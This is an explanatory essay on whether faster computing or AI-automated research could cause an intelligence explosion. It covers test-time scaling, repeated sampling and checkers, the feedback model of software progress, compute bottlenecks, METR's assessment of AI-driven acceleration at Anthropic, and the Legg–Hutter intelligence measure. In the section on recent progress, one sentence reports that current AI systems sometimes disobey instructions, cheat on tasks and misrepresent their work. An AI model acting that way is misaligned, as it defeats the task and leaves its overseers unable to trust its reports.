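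Accuracy levels off later on harder questions. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on several tests and finds that accuracy rises rapidly and then plateaus. On easier mathematics tests such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the plateau comes at fewer than 10^16 operations per question. It comes much later on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This is partly because a model that already answers nearly all the easy questions has little left to gain from more time.

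More time can also make results worse. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models on 496 long tasks involving web search, coding, reasoning and software tools. In one experiment they varied how long the agents worked, telling any agent that tried to stop early to keep going until it had used up its token allowance.

Most agents improved at first as their token allowance grew, then levelled off or got worse, and some got no benefit even at the start. On the search tasks, Qwen3-235B made statistically significant gains at each step from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens, but not from 112,000 to 128,000. Agents often failed with a large allowance on tasks that they had completed with a smaller one. Li and colleagues suspect that the accumulated record of earlier work interfered with the agents' reasoning, although chance also played a part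 because every run started afresh. Advice from GPT-5, a stronger model, raised the scores, especially in coding, but they still levelled off or fell as the allowance grew.

These results concern 2025 models and rather crude ways of making them keep reasoning, so they don't establish a general limit on thinking time. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes the best reasoning length as specific to the model and the problem. A better model or method can therefore move the plateau.

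In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), for example, an average of 53.8% of runs across 27 combinations of models, tests and methods for revising answers got stuck within the first four rounds, returning to much the same answer instead of exploring others. A simple change to the procedure let the models escape and reach correct answers that separate attempts had not found. The models already had the extra time, but it became useful only after somebody improved how they used it.

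### What they gain from trying many times

A model can also use computing power to make many separate attempts at the same problem. If it has a 1% chance of solving the problem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 - (1 - p)^n. If p is zero, as it presumably is for a dog playing chess, that chance stays at zero however many attempts are made.

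*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that separate attempts work better than attempts made one after another, in both mathematics and coding. The main reason is that separate attempts explore more of the possible solutions, while current models tend to repeat themselves when they can see their earlier attempts. One fast mind might still be able to do whatever a group can, because it could also start afresh each time.

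Once a correct answer has been found, somebody still has to recognise it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed existing records of models attempting the same mathematics problems many times. They measured how often at least one attempt was right, which is the success rate an automatic checker that never makes mistakes could achieve. They compared this with how often the most common answer was right, which is the success rate when the attempts vote.

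| Model and test | Attempts per problem | Right on a single attempt | At least one attempt right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 256 | about 27% | 88% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 100% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 10,000 | 27% | 98% | not measured |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 10,000 | 48% | 98% | not measured |

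The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. All the models are weak by current standards, so the pattern matters more than the scores.

On MATH-500, voting stopped helping after about 64 attempts. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With a few attempts, the right answer might win the vote by luck, but with a thousand, the wrong answer will almost certainly win. With a perfect checker, twenty attempts would almost certainly be enough to find a right answer.

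On the MATH test, the 8-billion-parameter model did much worse than the larger one on a single attempt, but both reached 98% with 10,000 attempts and a perfect checker. Many attempts can therefore make up for much of a weaker model's lack of ability, provided it has some chance of success and success is easy to recognise.

Even with a perfect checker, additional attempts bring diminishing returns. The first attempts solve the easy problems, leaving those the model rarely solves. Bay and Yearick show that the share of unsolved problems can fall as a power of the number of attempts n, such as 1/√n. In that example, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts, and halving it again takes sixteen times as many as at the start.

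Real checkers also make mistakes. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) cites a result by Stroebl and colleagues that a checker's errors limit how much repeated attempts can help. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. It will accept about ten wrong answers for every right one. Making a million attempts instead of a thousand does not improve this ratio.

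Proof-checking software is a nearly perfect checker for mathematics, if somebody has stated the theorem correctly. Programmers can test code, but a faulty program may still pass the tests. Many other tasks have no reliable checker. When Li and colleagues gave agents four attempts at a task instead of one, the rate of at least one success rose by about half. But the agents often failed to choose the successful attempt, and GPT-5 was generally even worse at choosing it.

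### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

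The agents worked for a combined 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. If the work divided perfectly, a single agent would have needed that long to do it, and one running 10,000 times as fast would have needed 88 hours. The result shows that very large amounts of computing can contribute to a major discovery when software can check the proof.

A single success can't show how much of it came from speed or scale alone. Measuring that would require giving the same problem to 100 agents for longer, to 10,000 agents built on a weaker model, and to one much faster agent. A single success also doesn't show how the chance of success rises with the number of agents, and an earlier model might have failed even with a million.

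The origin of the central idea is also in dispute, according to Live Science. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started with a promising direction, and the 88 hours don't measure how long it would take to find one.

Such efforts may soon be much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better hardware and algorithms together will cut the cost of running a given AI workload by three quarters each year. After five years, the money needed to run 10,000 agents today would run about 10 million. Work that is now possible but very expensive would become routine, even if no individual agent became more intelligent. But given the diminishing returns described above, 10 million agents may not be able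 to solve problems that 10,000 could not.

### When a speed explosion would bring an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) raises the general form of this worry in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objecting that exponential growth in computing may produce only linear gains in ability. The competitive programming results fit this pattern, since each doubling of the reasoning length adds about the same number of percentage points.

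Suppose every doubling of computing adds one point of ability, with no upper limit. The table counts completed doublings under the growth patterns from the previous section.

| How computing grows | Points after 4 years | Points after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 2 | 10 |
| Doubles every nine months | 5 | 26 |
| AI speeds up chip design, but fabrication takes a year per doubling | 2 | 18 |
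| The original four-year series | infinite | no meaningful value |

In the first two rows, computing grows exponentially but ability grows only linearly, and the third row soon follows the same pattern. A speed explosion of this kind might never feel like an intelligence explosion, because ability would rise by the same amount each year. Only the four-year series overcomes the diminishing returns, by fitting infinitely many doublings into a finite time, which is physically impossible. Physical limits allow ordinary computers on Earth about fifty doublings, so under this assumption computing could add at most about fifty points.

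Fifty points might still be a large gain, depending on how much one point is worth and on the scale of intelligence used, which a later section covers. The returns may also be better than logarithmic. If ability rose with the square root of computing, for example, exponential growth in computing would produce exponential growth in ability at half the rate. Genewein and colleagues consider anything from linear to exponential growth in ability possible. They cite evidence that scores on many tests have recently risen faster than linearly, but algorithms and training methods improved over the same period, so the scores don't isolate the effect of more computing.

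A speed explosion is therefore most likely to make AI more intelligent in areas where programs keep finding better answers when given more time and answers are easy to check, such as mathematics. It would do less in areas where progress depends on slow events in the physical world. A biologist thinking a million times as fast as a human would wait the equivalent of about 80,000 years for a month-long experiment to finish. Hutter suspected that an agent that speeds up alone would face this limit.

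AI research is closer to mathematics in this respect, because its experiments consist mostly of running programs. Faster computers would speed up both the AI systems doing the research and their experiments, as in Hutter's case of equal speed-up. A thousandfold increase could fit up to a thousand years of research into one year. The researchers would be no more intelligent at first. But if they used the time to find much better learning algorithms, their successors would be more intelligent, and an intelligence explosion could follow. If there were few better algorithms to find, the speed explosion would produce very fast AI systems of about the same intelligence.

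## Could intelligence explode with no new computers?

In 2012 Hutter thought it implausible that intelligence could explode while computing resources stayed fixed. An intelligence singularity is impossible without new hardware, because a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, and one of these must be the most intelligent. But an intelligence explosion only requires the best program to be far above the human level, and nobody knows how intelligent the best program for today's data centres would be.

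Eth and Davidson (2025) argue the opposite in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* If AI systems could do all the work of AI research, they could improve network designs, training methods, data and the tools they use. Each improvement would make these automated researchers more capable or cheaper to run. Eth and Davidson call the runaway version of this a software intelligence explosion. It needs no factories, so an improved system can start work on its successor almost immediately. They think the first systems able to automate AI research fully might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, on the same computers.

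Much of the case depends on how many AI researchers today's computers could run. In a GovAI paper, Chan and co-authors estimate this number for OpenAI, which can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems.

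### The feedback model

The usual model follows algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing a program needs to reach a given level of performance. If this year's methods can train a model as good as last year's with a third of the computing, efficiency has tripled. The starting point is a formula for research progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 - β)

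A is efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much adding labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.7, they make progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating.

The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time efficiency doubles, the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β. If β is 1, they take as long to raise efficiency from 100 to 101 as from 1 to 2.

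Now suppose AI systems do all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing available, C, multiplied by efficiency, so L = CA. If each AI researcher needs half as much computing, the same computers can run twice as many. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ - β)

With fixed computing, δ × C^λ is a constant, so we get the earlier equation for linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth, with an exponent of 1 + λ - β. Efficiency grows exponentially if λ equals β. If λ is larger than β, the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the research, and efficiency grows hyperbolically.

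Researchers often summarise this as the returns ratio, λ/β. A ratio of 2 means efficiency doubles twice for every doubling of research effort. The ratio and the exponent are both above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Chan and co-authors use r for the ratio, while Ord uses it for the exponent. The two values are equal when β is 1 but can otherwise differ a good deal.

### Ten doublings

Chan and co-authors use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as central estimates. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39, so it rises by a factor of 1.31 (2^0.39) whenever efficiency doubles. Each doubling therefore takes 0.76 (1/1.31) times as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly better software doubles the efficiency of training. The next takes 3.4 months, the one after that 2.6, and the first ten take 17.7 months in total.

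The table compares this with other values of λ and β, again with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

| λ | β | Returns ratio | Exponent | Each doubling's length compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.76 times | 12 days | 17.7 months |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.87 times | 39 days | 26 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | the same | 4.5 months | 45 months |
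| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.23 times | 29 months | 136 months |

Ten doublings, which make AI about 1,000 times as efficient, take a year and a half in the first row and more than eleven years in the last. The first two rows have almost the same returns ratio but accelerate at different rates. The ratio determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply.

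In the first row, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's rate takes five weeks. Li, Gao and colleagues calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) that efficiency would become infinite after 19 months if the formula held forever. Chan and co-authors regard that infinity as a point where the model breaks down (a later section covers when such growth is truly singular). These dates are implications of the formula, not forecasts, and they assume that AI does all the research, the estimates are right and stay constant, and nothing else slows progress.

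### How good are the estimates?

A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is odd, because λ is supposed to account for duplicated work, and economists usually assume it is at most 1. The supplement to the GovAI paper doesn't justify the value. It averages the central estimates for three areas of AI from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill themselves call estimates of λ above 1 unrealistic. They explain that there isn't enough data to estimate λ and β separately, and hope the ratio between them is more reliable.

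If the ratio is right but λ is really 1, then β is about 0.72 and ten doublings take 22 months instead of 17.7. If λ is 0.7, they take 26 months. Progress still accelerates in both cases, so the argument doesn't depend on the strange value of λ, although that value makes the acceleration look sharper.

The ratio is also very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1, but the other two extend well below it, one of them to 0.38.

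Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in each area. This misses ideas from other areas, such as residual connections, a technique used in language models that owes a lot to computer vision. Effort outside an area has probably grown more slowly than effort inside it, in which case the true ratio is higher than the estimate. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of progress for each area, not a yearly record, so they had to assume that efficiency had improved at a constant rate.

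A more worrying problem for an explosion on fixed computers is that all the data come from years when computing was growing fast. Some improvements, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), bring large gains when training uses a lot of computing but fairly small ones when it doesn't. The estimates may therefore attribute to software some progress that depended on more computers, and Chan and co-authors acknowledge that the ratio would be lower if computing stopped growing. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools, and including these could raise the ratio.

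### An explosion that runs out of steam

A returns ratio below 1 would not rule out an intelligence explosion. The calculation above starts at today's pace of progress, as though AI systems had merely replaced existing researchers. Eth and Davidson expect automation to increase the number of researchers by orders of magnitude straight away, so progress would become much faster even before any feedback, whether or not it then accelerated further.

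In the last row of the table, λ = 0.7 and β = 1. If automation suddenly multiplied research labour by 100 in this case, progress would become 100^0.7, or about 25, times as fast. The first ten doublings would take 5.4 months instead of 136. Each doubling would still take 1.23 times as long as the one before, so the next ten would take 43 months.

At today's pace, ten doublings take 45 months, so this would compress nearly four years of progress into less than six months. Chan and co-authors define an intelligence explosion by its pace, so they would count this as one. By Hutter's definition, it would count only if a thousandfold gain in efficiency took AI far beyond the human level. Progress can keep accelerating only if the ratio is above 1, but a large initial jump can also produce an explosion, even if progress then gradually slows.

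The jump could be much smaller than the formula implies, because the formula puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. It predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even an unlimited supply of the best researchers couldn't do this in five minutes, since they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They add that economists developed the formula for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In their view, it may not hold when the number of researchers grows by orders of magnitude within a few years.

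### More researchers or better ones?

Ord's objection that such models describe a "labour explosion" applies here, because A measures efficiency and nothing in the equation makes any researcher more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill make the same point by noting that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic, would arguably have little impact on the world.

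Ord still treats the model as something of a lower bound, since the option of also making AI more intelligent can't slow down researchers who choose well. But this bound depends on the model's other assumptions. If a shortage of experiments holds back research on efficiency, for example, progress could be slower than the model predicts.

The link between efficiency and intelligence depends on which kind of efficiency improves. Chan and co-authors consider two cases:

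| What becomes more efficient | What the same computers can then do | Link to research labour |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model | run more AI researchers of the same ability | twice the efficiency gives twice as many researchers |
| Training a model | train more capable AI researchers | unknown; the model assumes that twice the efficiency is worth twice as many researchers |

The model fits the first case better, but the estimates of λ and β come from data on the second. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar in both cases.

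Better training is the more direct route to an intelligence explosion. Making training ten times more efficient has much the same effect as training on ten times as many computers, so it can produce a more capable system. The size of the improvement depends on the same diminishing returns that weaken the link between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion.

Modelling intelligence rather than efficiency could make an explosion look either more or less likely. A single brilliant researcher may achieve what no number of mediocre ones could. If so, greater capability is worth more than is assumed in the model. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute. If the output of research is intelligence, past research has achieved less for the same effort, and the estimated ratio falls.

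### Do the good ideas run out?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later one takes longer to catch. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad grants that AIs doing research could keep up with a large body of knowledge more easily than people can, but the remaining problems would be just as hard for them.

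The feedback model already includes diminishing research productivity, through β. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion also assume it, but thinks its effects would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement. In the model, whether those effects prevent an explosion depends on how quickly the workforce grows.

Falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, as Thorstad's example of Moore's law shows. The 18-fold rise in research effort described earlier is only a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times. The returns ratio was therefore about 5, even though each doubling of density was harder than the last. The ratio for labour alone would be lower, because this measure of effort includes spending on equipment.

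Thorstad's more powerful objection is that a few past observations can't show that high returns will last. He makes it against Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent designers would produce at least proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad notes that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained.

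The estimates of λ and β draw on more data, but they also describe only the past. Chan and co-authors agree that the returns ratio must eventually fall below 1 as software nears its limits, but don't know how much progress is possible before then. If the ratio fell below 1 after three doublings of efficiency, acceleration would stop once AI was eight times as efficient, and if it fell below 1 after ten, once AI was about 1,000 times as efficient. The data therefore give more support to the claim that progress would begin to accelerate than to any claim about how long the acceleration would last.

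Thorstad also worries that bottlenecks would limit AI research, as fabrication time limits progress in chips. If AI did 26% of researchers' work instantly and nothing else changed, the other 74% would limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times. At 90% the limit would be 10 times, and at 99% it would be 100 times. Automating the last few tasks can therefore speed up research more than automating all the earlier ones did.

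Davidson and colleagues give a partial answer in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Automation can activate both feedback loops, which together can offset diminishing returns. Chan and co-authors conclude from this that fast enough automation could in principle overcome the bottlenecks. But the result relies on progress in hardware as well as software, so it gives less support for an explosion on fixed computers. There is also no good data on which research tasks will resist automation.

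### Experiments need computers too

AI researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments, which use computing power. If automation multiplies the number of researchers by 1,000 but the computers stay the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. The effect on progress depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for experiments.

| How labour and computing combine | Effect of more AI labour on fixed computers | What continued acceleration requires |
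|---|---|---|
| Labour can replace computing | research effort keeps growing with labour | a returns ratio above 1 |
| An intermediate case, with computing weighted two-thirds | eight times the labour doubles research effort | a returns ratio above 3 |
| Each is of little use without the other | research effort reaches a ceiling | more computers |

Ho and Whitfill use the middle row as a baseline and base its two-thirds figure on research budgets. OpenAI spent about $1 billion on computing for research in 2024 and $700 million on salaries, which puts computing at 59% of the total, and a more careful calculation gives about 75%. In the baseline case, fixed computing cuts the effective returns ratio to a third. All of their central estimates then fall below 1, so each doubling would take longer than the last.

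Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to try to find out which row is right. Their two analyses gave conflicting answers. In the first, labour could readily replace computing. In the second, they assumed that useful experiments have to be close in scale to the largest training runs, and found that labour and computing were very strong complements, as in the last row.

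Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for an experiment of a given size, but they also allow larger effective training runs on the same computers. If experiments have to grow in proportion to those runs, each one still takes the same share of the available computing, and researchers can't run any more of them than before.

Chan and co-authors call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. But researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success, and AI might learn to do it better. Ho and Whitfill would like companies to test this directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much they discover.

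Even a firm ceiling on the speed of software progress could allow a short burst of very fast progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a similarly titled online post, gives an example in which unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. Suppose progress jumped to that ceiling tomorrow and β were 1. The first month would bring about 11 months of progress at today's pace, and the first year would bring about 26 months in total. The second year would add only four and a half months, because problems would keep getting harder and extra labour could no longer make up for it.

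Training also requires data, and Chan and co-authors argue that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This partly applies to AI research, since an agent can change a training method and measure whether it works better. In biology, such feedback may come only from slow and expensive experiments, so a software explosion might raise intelligence much more in some fields than in others.

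### Training the next model

A better training method can't make an AI company's researchers more capable until the company has trained a model with it. Large training runs can take three months or more. In the 1.40 example, the third doubling of efficiency takes less than three months and the tenth takes 12 days, so efficiency would double several times during a single run.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms could also shorten training. After nine doublings in efficiency, a run that takes three months today would take about four hours, but it would produce a model no better than today's. A company can use an efficiency gain to train the same model sooner or a better model in the same time, and any part of the gain it uses for one is unavailable for the other.

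Companies can also improve an existing model by training it further or giving it better tools. Ord notes that the feedback loops take anywhere from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, to months for the main training run, to decades for a new way of printing chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. An AI system that repeatedly redesigns its own tools might become somewhat more useful, but the underlying model would stay the same.

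Retraining is more likely to slow an explosion than to prevent one. If each training run took three months and produced a model ten times as efficient as the last, efficiency would rise 10,000-fold in a year. A minimum training time matters much more for whether growth can become infinite.

### What has happened so far

AI systems are quickly taking over AI research. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports that they completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. At OpenAI, coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Li, Gao and colleagues point out that numbers like OpenAI's measure the agents' activity but not how much effective research labour they provide, let alone the returns ratio.

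The best evidence about the effect on progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computing, staff numbers and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

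The main measurement uses an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. The estimate may be higher for Anthropic alone because the index understated its earlier progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

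METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it in the next year. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

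The assessment is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research at one company. It is much weaker evidence for a software intelligence explosion, because Anthropic's computing kept growing throughout. A doubling of the pace is also consistent with a returns ratio above or below 1, since adding a lot of AI labour produces a jump in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to see whether progress keeps accelerating when AI does nearly all the research and computing has stopped growing. Chan and co-authors think the gains from automation are not yet large enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computers, though they believe the newest systems are probably getting close.

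AI systems can't yet do all of the research. Chan and co-authors note in the GovAI paper that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days. Systems that score well on tests also don't always make people more productive. However, one automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference.

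AI models are improving quickly, so these weaknesses may not last long. But the feedback model assumes that AI can do all of the research, including coming up with ideas. As long as people have to supply the best ideas, running a million more AI researchers will mostly speed up the rest of the work.

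## Can intelligence be measured, and does it have a maximum?

Computing resources can be measured on a scale with no upper limit. A computer that performs 2 × 10^15 operations per second does twice as much calculation as one that performs 10^15. People can disagree about whether to count memory as well as arithmetic, but it clearly makes sense to ask how fast computing resources are doubling, or whether they could become infinite.

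Intelligence has no agreed absolute scale. IQ scores show where a person stands relative to other people, with the average set at 100, so someone with an IQ of 150 isn't one and a half times as intelligent as the average person, and an IQ of 1,000 is meaningless. Claiming an intelligence explosion requires a way to tell that one mind is far more intelligent than another. Claiming an intelligence singularity also requires a scale that goes to infinity, and a reason to think that infinity on that scale means infinite intelligence.

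Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Ord gives the example of the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently. On that view, two systems with identical skills differ in intelligence if one needed a thousand times as much data to learn them.

Even an agreed ranking of AI systems would not show how fast they are improving. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about the pace of AI progress need an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Test scores can usually show which of two systems is better, but not how much better. Lewis notes, for example, that any success rate above zero at making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative, and raising the rate further would matter much less.

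### The Legg–Hutter measure

The most ambitious attempt at a universal scale comes from Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence, took their common core to be an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and defined it mathematically.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess. Almost any game, puzzle or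 test fits this framework.

When agents are compared by their total reward, the result can depend on how many rounds are counted. An agent that earns 0.9 per round has 90 after 100 rounds, while one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1 per round has only 36. After 1,000 rounds, however, the explorer is ahead, 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose how far ahead an agent should look, so they consider only environments in which the total reward, over all time, can never exceed 1.

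An agent's intelligence is then its average performance over all computable environments, meaning all those that a computer program could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(-K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

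There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data is the best. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ - 20k³ + 70k² - 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 for the fifth. Designers of intelligence tests mark 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule.

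A complex environment can be easy. If an enormously complicated world always gives an agent the maximum reward, doing nothing is a perfect strategy.

V always lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to no more than 1, so every agent's score also lies between 0 and 1.

### AIXI, the highest possible score

Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the long run. No computer program can carry out this calculation exactly. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum of intelligence, which real systems can approach only from below.

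AIXI has to learn which environment it is in, so a specialised program may do better on a particular set of tests. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is certain to win only when the range of tasks is broad enough. They also point out that the measure applies to a way of learning, so a fair test would compare a trained language model with AIXI after AIXI had seen the same training data.

A maximum level of intelligence would rule out only an intelligence singularity on this scale. If humans scored 0.001, an AI system could still score hundreds of times as much. Hutter acknowledges that a maximum makes an intelligence explosion impossible at face value, but adds that even tiny differences near the top might decide which agents survive in a competitive society, much as a split second can decide a race. He admits the analogy is weak.

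### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Sorting a list takes one short command in some languages and dozens of lines in others. Legg and Hutter therefore define complexity relative to a "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the programs. Many machines could serve as the reference, and critics object that the choice between them is arbitrary.

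This choice can change which of two agents is more intelligent. Suppose only two environments matter, a board game and a trading game. Agent A scores 0.8 in the board game and 0.2 in the trading game, and agent B does the reverse. The example uses unrealistically short programs to keep the numbers simple.

| Reference machine | Weight of board game | Weight of trading game | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
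|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game takes 1 bit, trading game 3 bits | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.425 | 0.2 |
| Board game takes 3 bits, trading game 1 bit | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.425 |

The usual reply is that any such machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so the complexity measured on two machines can differ by no more than the translator's length. That difference matters little for very long programs, but it matters for short ones, which carry most of the weight. With a 100-bit translator, switching machines could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed that scores on this measure depend entirely on the choice of machine. AIXI's behaviour also depends on that choice, and a bad one can make AIXI perform terribly by ordinary standards.

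*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor altogether as a basis for the definition. Legg and Hutter's defence is that intelligence means choosing what is most likely to work given what one knows, even if that choice fails. In their example, a stranger offers you twenty $10 notes one at a time, and you have received the money every time you said yes. Saying yes to the thirteenth is the intelligent choice, even if the stranger secretly plans to shoot you for it. This is a good reason to separate intelligence from luck, but it doesn't settle which language we should use to measure simplicity.

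The measure is therefore more useful for thinking about intelligence than for measuring it. Nobody can calculate a person's score, and Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the measure literally. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could give more weight to tasks people care about now or might care about in future.

### Noughts and crosses, chess and the real world

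Hutter uses games to show what a maximum of intelligence would mean. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, the best strategy would never lose and would win whenever the opponent allowed it. A program can learn such a strategy by playing against itself, and after that nothing can play more intelligently. A speed explosion in this world would make the games faster but would not increase intelligence.

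Perfect play also exists in chess. A program could in principle follow every possible line of moves to the end of the game and choose the best, but there are far too many lines for any real computer. Chess programs can keep getting closer to the maximum without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. He notes that it is easy to invent games for which the whole accessible universe would not be enough.

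The examples also show that humans can be much closer to the maximum in some tasks than in others. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, whereas chess programs now easily beat the best human players. The real world is much richer than chess, which suggests that there is more room above us, but Hutter can't rule out that people are already close to the maximum. He points out that behaviour once considered irrational often turns out to make sense given the right goal. If we are near the maximum, even AI systems with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but not incomprehensibly so.

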